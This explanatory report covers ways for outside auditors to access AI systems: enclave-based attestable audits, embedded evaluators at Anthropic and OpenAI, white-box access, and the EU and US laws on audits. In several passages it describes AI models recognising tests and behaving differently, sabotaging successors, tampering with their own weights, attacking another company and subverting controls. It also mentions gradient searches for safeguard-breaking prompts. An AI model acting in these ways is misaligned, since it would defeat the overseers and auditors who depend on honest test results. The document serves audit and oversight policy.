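*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a University of Cambridge prototype that provides two things the Gemini pilots left out, a public result and proof that the tested model is the one people use. An enclave runs the test and publishes a signed statement in a public log. The statement links the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, without disclosing the model, code or questions themselves. The model that serves customers also runs in an enclave, which compares the model's hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Customers can then verify that their answers come from the model that received the published score.

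The prototype ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model whose weights are public, so the test involved no real secrets. Amazon's enclaves had no GPU, and the researchers had to compress the model to fit. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), compared with $0.12 on the GPU. Most of that 48-fold difference came from using CPUs instead of a GPU, and the enclave itself only about doubled the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of as little as five times with suitable GPUs.

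Users of Amazon's enclaves have to trust Amazon, which both makes the technology and runs the cloud. The researchers suggest repeating an audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that people can choose which attestation to believe. But this would make the model's weights and the audit questions less safe, because a flaw in any one of the enclaves could leak them.

### Models that need many chips

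Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fit on one H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 H100s for its weights alone. Trask and colleagues write that frontier models are growing beyond trillions of parameters and name clusters of enclaves with encrypted connections as the next milestone.

According to the 2024 account, even when the connections are encrypted, the timing of traffic between chips could reveal proprietary details of a model. The number of chips also roughly indicates the model's size. Tinfoil (2026), a company that offers a similar enclave system for audits, considers even the size of the weights highly sensitive.

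Speed is probably a smaller problem. The 2026 report puts the slowdown from using an enclave at under 5%, though this figure comes from NVIDIA's 2023 tests, not the pilot. Commercial services already run models in enclaves on a large scale. Miller says Phala was processing roughly 40 to 75 billion tokens a day from a single reseller before its breach. But such services only have to protect customers from the provider, not run secret code from two parties who distrust each other.

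Trask and colleagues also speculate that enclaves could help contain very capable models during dangerous tests, such as tests of hacking ability. They suggest that if a model tampered with its own weights or test environment, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would halt immediately. This does not follow from their design, in which the enclave takes the hashes as the software loads. To catch tampering during a test, the enclave would have to keep measuring the software and weights while the model runs.

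## Choosing a form of access and requiring it by law

The Christchurch auditors queried data without seeing it, and AVERI tested Gemini with secret questions inside an enclave. Since October 2026, a few auditors have also had staff working inside an AI company. A regulator choosing among these forms of access should first decide what question it wants the audit to answer.

| Form of access | What it can establish | What it hides | Who can stop it |
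|---|---|---|---|
| Remote query | Patterns in the records the owner loaded | The records, from the auditor | The owner, by rejecting the code or withholding the result |
| Double-blind evaluation | How one version of a model answers the auditor's questions | The weights, from the auditor, and the questions, from the owner | Either side before the run, and whoever started the enclave at any time |
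| Placed staff | How the company trains, tests and monitors its models | Much of the evidence, from the public | The company, which decides what the staff may see |

A remote query can show whether a recommender favours violent videos. A double-blind evaluation is better for testing whether a chatbot would help someone make a biological weapon, because the questions have to stay secret. Neither would reveal that a company's monitors had missed most of a model's misbehaviour, or that a manager had overruled a warning.

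### Evaluators inside the company

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough. A model can do harm inside the company long before then, for example by sabotaging its successor. The risk also depends on the procedures around the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place where staff use it. And a model may recognise a test and behave differently.

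Apollo's example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so Apollo argues that tests of the final version could not have caught it. An enclave could hold an earlier version, but the auditor would have to know which one to request. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, so it had an interest in the conclusion. Its point about procedures is still hard to address with software, because a company's working practices can't be loaded into a Datasite.

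Anthropic was the first of the two companies to start. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic reasons that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, but outsiders can study the material and publish their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices, on its equipment, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in predefined categories, and it decides what falls into them.

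METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research, soon showed the effect of that power. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to identify the conclusions that depended on redacted evidence. It also acknowledged that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, although structured transparency was supposed to reduce the need for such trusted third parties.

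OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November 2026, names four AI research organisations as assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce staff approved by OpenAI can use a handful of models and read their raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. OpenAI decides whether to grant further access and can request redactions. Transluce takes no payment. It will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

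The agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. At least one such model is in the pilot, so Transluce could find the kind of danger Apollo warns about and be unable to tell the public.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out some of Apollo's terms. Six people will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further condition that Apollo cannot publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. METR has more freedom and can set its own priorities within its assignment, which is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run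 (training by trial and reward). Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce writes that its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. She values those conversations because employees "help you find your blind spots". Auditors who use remote queries don't get that help, since they have to know what to ask before writing the code. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

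An auditor could also combine the methods. Evaluators inside Google might have been able to read the proprietary code that AVERI could not inspect, and to check that the weights in the enclave matched the public model. Placed staff often work on the company's own devices, so an enclave would better protect test questions from the company.

### Testing answers or inspecting the model

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than black-box access, which lets them only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights and internal calculations. The paper also recommends giving auditors information from outside the model, such as documentation and training data.

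The main argument for access beyond prompting is that it can find failures that ordinary questions miss. Even if an auditor sends 10,000 prompts and gets no harmful answers, the next prompt might produce one. With access to the model's gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output, the auditor can search directly for a prompt that breaks the safeguards. They can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to see whether it still has a dangerous ability that its refusals hide. Black-box tests also reveal little about why a model failed, which makes it hard to tell whether a fix will last.

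Owners can object that white-box access means handing over their most valuable asset. An enclave partly addresses this, because the auditor's code can examine the internals and release only a summary. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model can tell tests from ordinary use. The code could feed the model 1,000 secret prompts, half of them tests, and record its internal activity. It could then train a simple classifier on 800 of those recordings to separate the two groups and try it on the other 200. The auditor would receive only the classifier's accuracy on those 200. A score near 50% would mean the classifier had found no difference, while 95% would mean the model's internal activity differs between the two groups. The auditor would still have to rule out other explanations, such as the tests being longer.

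The design used for Gemini makes this harder because its redactions hide how the owner assembled the model, and the auditor's code has to attach to particular layers. The owner would have to disclose some of the structure or supply a realistic mock model. It would also have to limit how much raw internal data it releases, because enough of that data could help someone reconstruct parts of the model.

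Fine-tuning also needs far more memory. Fine-tuning all of a trillion-parameter model with a standard method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 200 H100s instead of 13, not counting memory for the data passing through the model. Methods that need less memory update only a small part of the model, but an auditor who found no hidden ability that way would have less reason to believe that none existed.

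White-box access also can't replace evidence about the company. Even a full set of weights doesn't show who ignored a warning, so a regulator investigating the company's conduct will find documents and interviews more useful than gradients.

### The case for legal rights

Beers and Toner argue that the obstacle to outside audits is now mainly legal. They say AI systems affect billions of people and need independent scrutiny, which owners have refused out of legitimate concerns about privacy, security and trade secrets. OpenMined's infrastructure lets researchers get answers without compromising any of these, so owners "can no longer use privacy, security, and IP as conclusive excuses". But owners can still reject any question, and some will. Beers and Toner therefore want policymakers to protect researchers from lawsuits and account suspensions, and to require owners to comply with important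 projects they would rather decline.

The premise about the technology is the weakest. When Beers and Toner wrote, the evidence came from two willing platforms and a rehearsal with public assets. They thought researchers had solved the foundational problems and larger models mainly needed more engineering. The Gemini pilot partly supports them, because it kept a commercial model's weights hidden from the auditor. But the auditor could not inspect all of Google's code, and researchers have since forged attestations on the type of hardware the pilot used. An owner of a more valuable model could still reasonably object on security grounds.

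The technology has also saved less paperwork than the argument implies. Beers and Toner report that the Dailymotion pilot avoided extensive legal review, but the 2026 report on Gemini identifies legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. Both accounts are plausible because Dailymotion released a few statistics, while Google and AVERI were handling secret weights and prompts about weapons.

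The reasons owners give for refusing access are not necessarily the real ones. Twitter's part in the Christchurch project collapsed after a new owner arrived and the responsible team left, and encryption could not have prevented that. A company may also refuse because reviewing code takes staff time, or because it expects an embarrassing result. This weakens the claim that technology has removed the obstacle, but it strengthens the case for legislation, since better software won't persuade an owner who fears what an audit would find.

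The case for legislation doesn't depend on perfect technology, because legislators can require access on the owner's premises, as bank supervisors have long had. Tested software strengthens a regulator's bargaining position. If a platform says it can't answer a question without exposing its users, the regulator can point to a way to do it.

A law would still have to deal with the owner's veto. An owner who reviews the code can block a query because it would leak someone's viewing history or because it would make the company look bad. Abolishing the review would also remove the privacy protection. A better rule would let the owner object on a short list of grounds and have someone else decide.

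Legal compulsion may also give a company a reason to leave data out. The pilots mostly avoided this problem because a company that volunteers has some reason to load complete data. A law that relied on OpenMined's simplest setup would need penalties for false data and inspectors who could compare the Datasite with the company's original logs.

### What current laws and proposals provide

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act comes closest to such a rule. It covers LinkedIn and other platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers propose their own questions, which must concern systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them. A regulator in the country where the platform is established vets the researchers and sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have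 the data or that access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information. If it asks for changes, it must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides.

The European Commission's delegated act, which sets the detailed rules, came into force on 29 October 2025. It allows access through a secure processing environment, where researchers analyse data under controlled conditions. A Datasite could plausibly form part of one, but the rules don't require PySyft or any other product. It is less clear whether a researcher who receives only the results of approved code has had "access to data" under the law. LinkedIn's auditors struggled because their mock data was too tidy, so a researcher with a legal right to data might reasonably ask to see the real records.

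The United States has a comparable proposal in the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which senators announced in December 2021 and which was still a proposal when Beers and Toner described it in 2025. Researchers would again choose the question, and social media companies would have to provide internal information for projects the National Science Foundation had vetted. Companies could comply by allowing remote queries, if the eventual rules accepted results in place of records. Neither measure is designed to give outsiders the weights of a model like Gemini.

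In July 2025 the EU published a code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Signing it is voluntary and gives a company a way to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act. The code's safety chapter commits signatories to using independent external evaluators for models that pose systemic risks, with exceptions, such as when a company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The company selects the evaluators and negotiates the tests with them. A double-blind evaluation could probably supply part of the evidence. The code leaves room for dispute over how much access is adequate, especially to a model's internals.

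Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 operations. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits begin a year later.

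The company chooses and pays the auditor. Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the governor's signature, neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the findings. The auditor must determine whether the company has complied with the act and with the safety framework it must publish. But the company writes that framework, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, so a developer with lax thresholds could follow them and pass.

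The auditor must receive all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The text doesn't specify whether this covers running tests on a model or inspecting its weights. Remote access alone would not satisfy the requirement, because the auditor also has to assess internal controls and the authority of senior staff. An enclave could still help check a test result the company reported. The company may impose security rules, including banning copying and requiring the auditor to review materials on its premises, so an auditor could not insist on working remotely.

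The act also leaves the standard of work largely open, referring to "generally accepted auditing standards" without naming any for AI safety. AVERI's *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) offers one candidate, a scale of four assurance levels that runs from time-limited audits to continuous checks designed to withstand deception by the company. Without such a scale, two auditors could both report substantial compliance after very different amounts of checking.

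The public will see a redacted report and a summary within 30 days of the company receiving the audit. The company must describe and justify its redactions as far as confidentiality allows. The engrossed text also gives state officials a redacted copy, but elsewhere it exempts any unredacted version they hold from freedom-of-information requests, so it is unclear when, if ever, officials could demand the full report. Levi and colleagues put the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to have the audit done, and $3 million for each later one. For any company large enough to need the audit, the first fine would be less than 0.2% of annual revenue.
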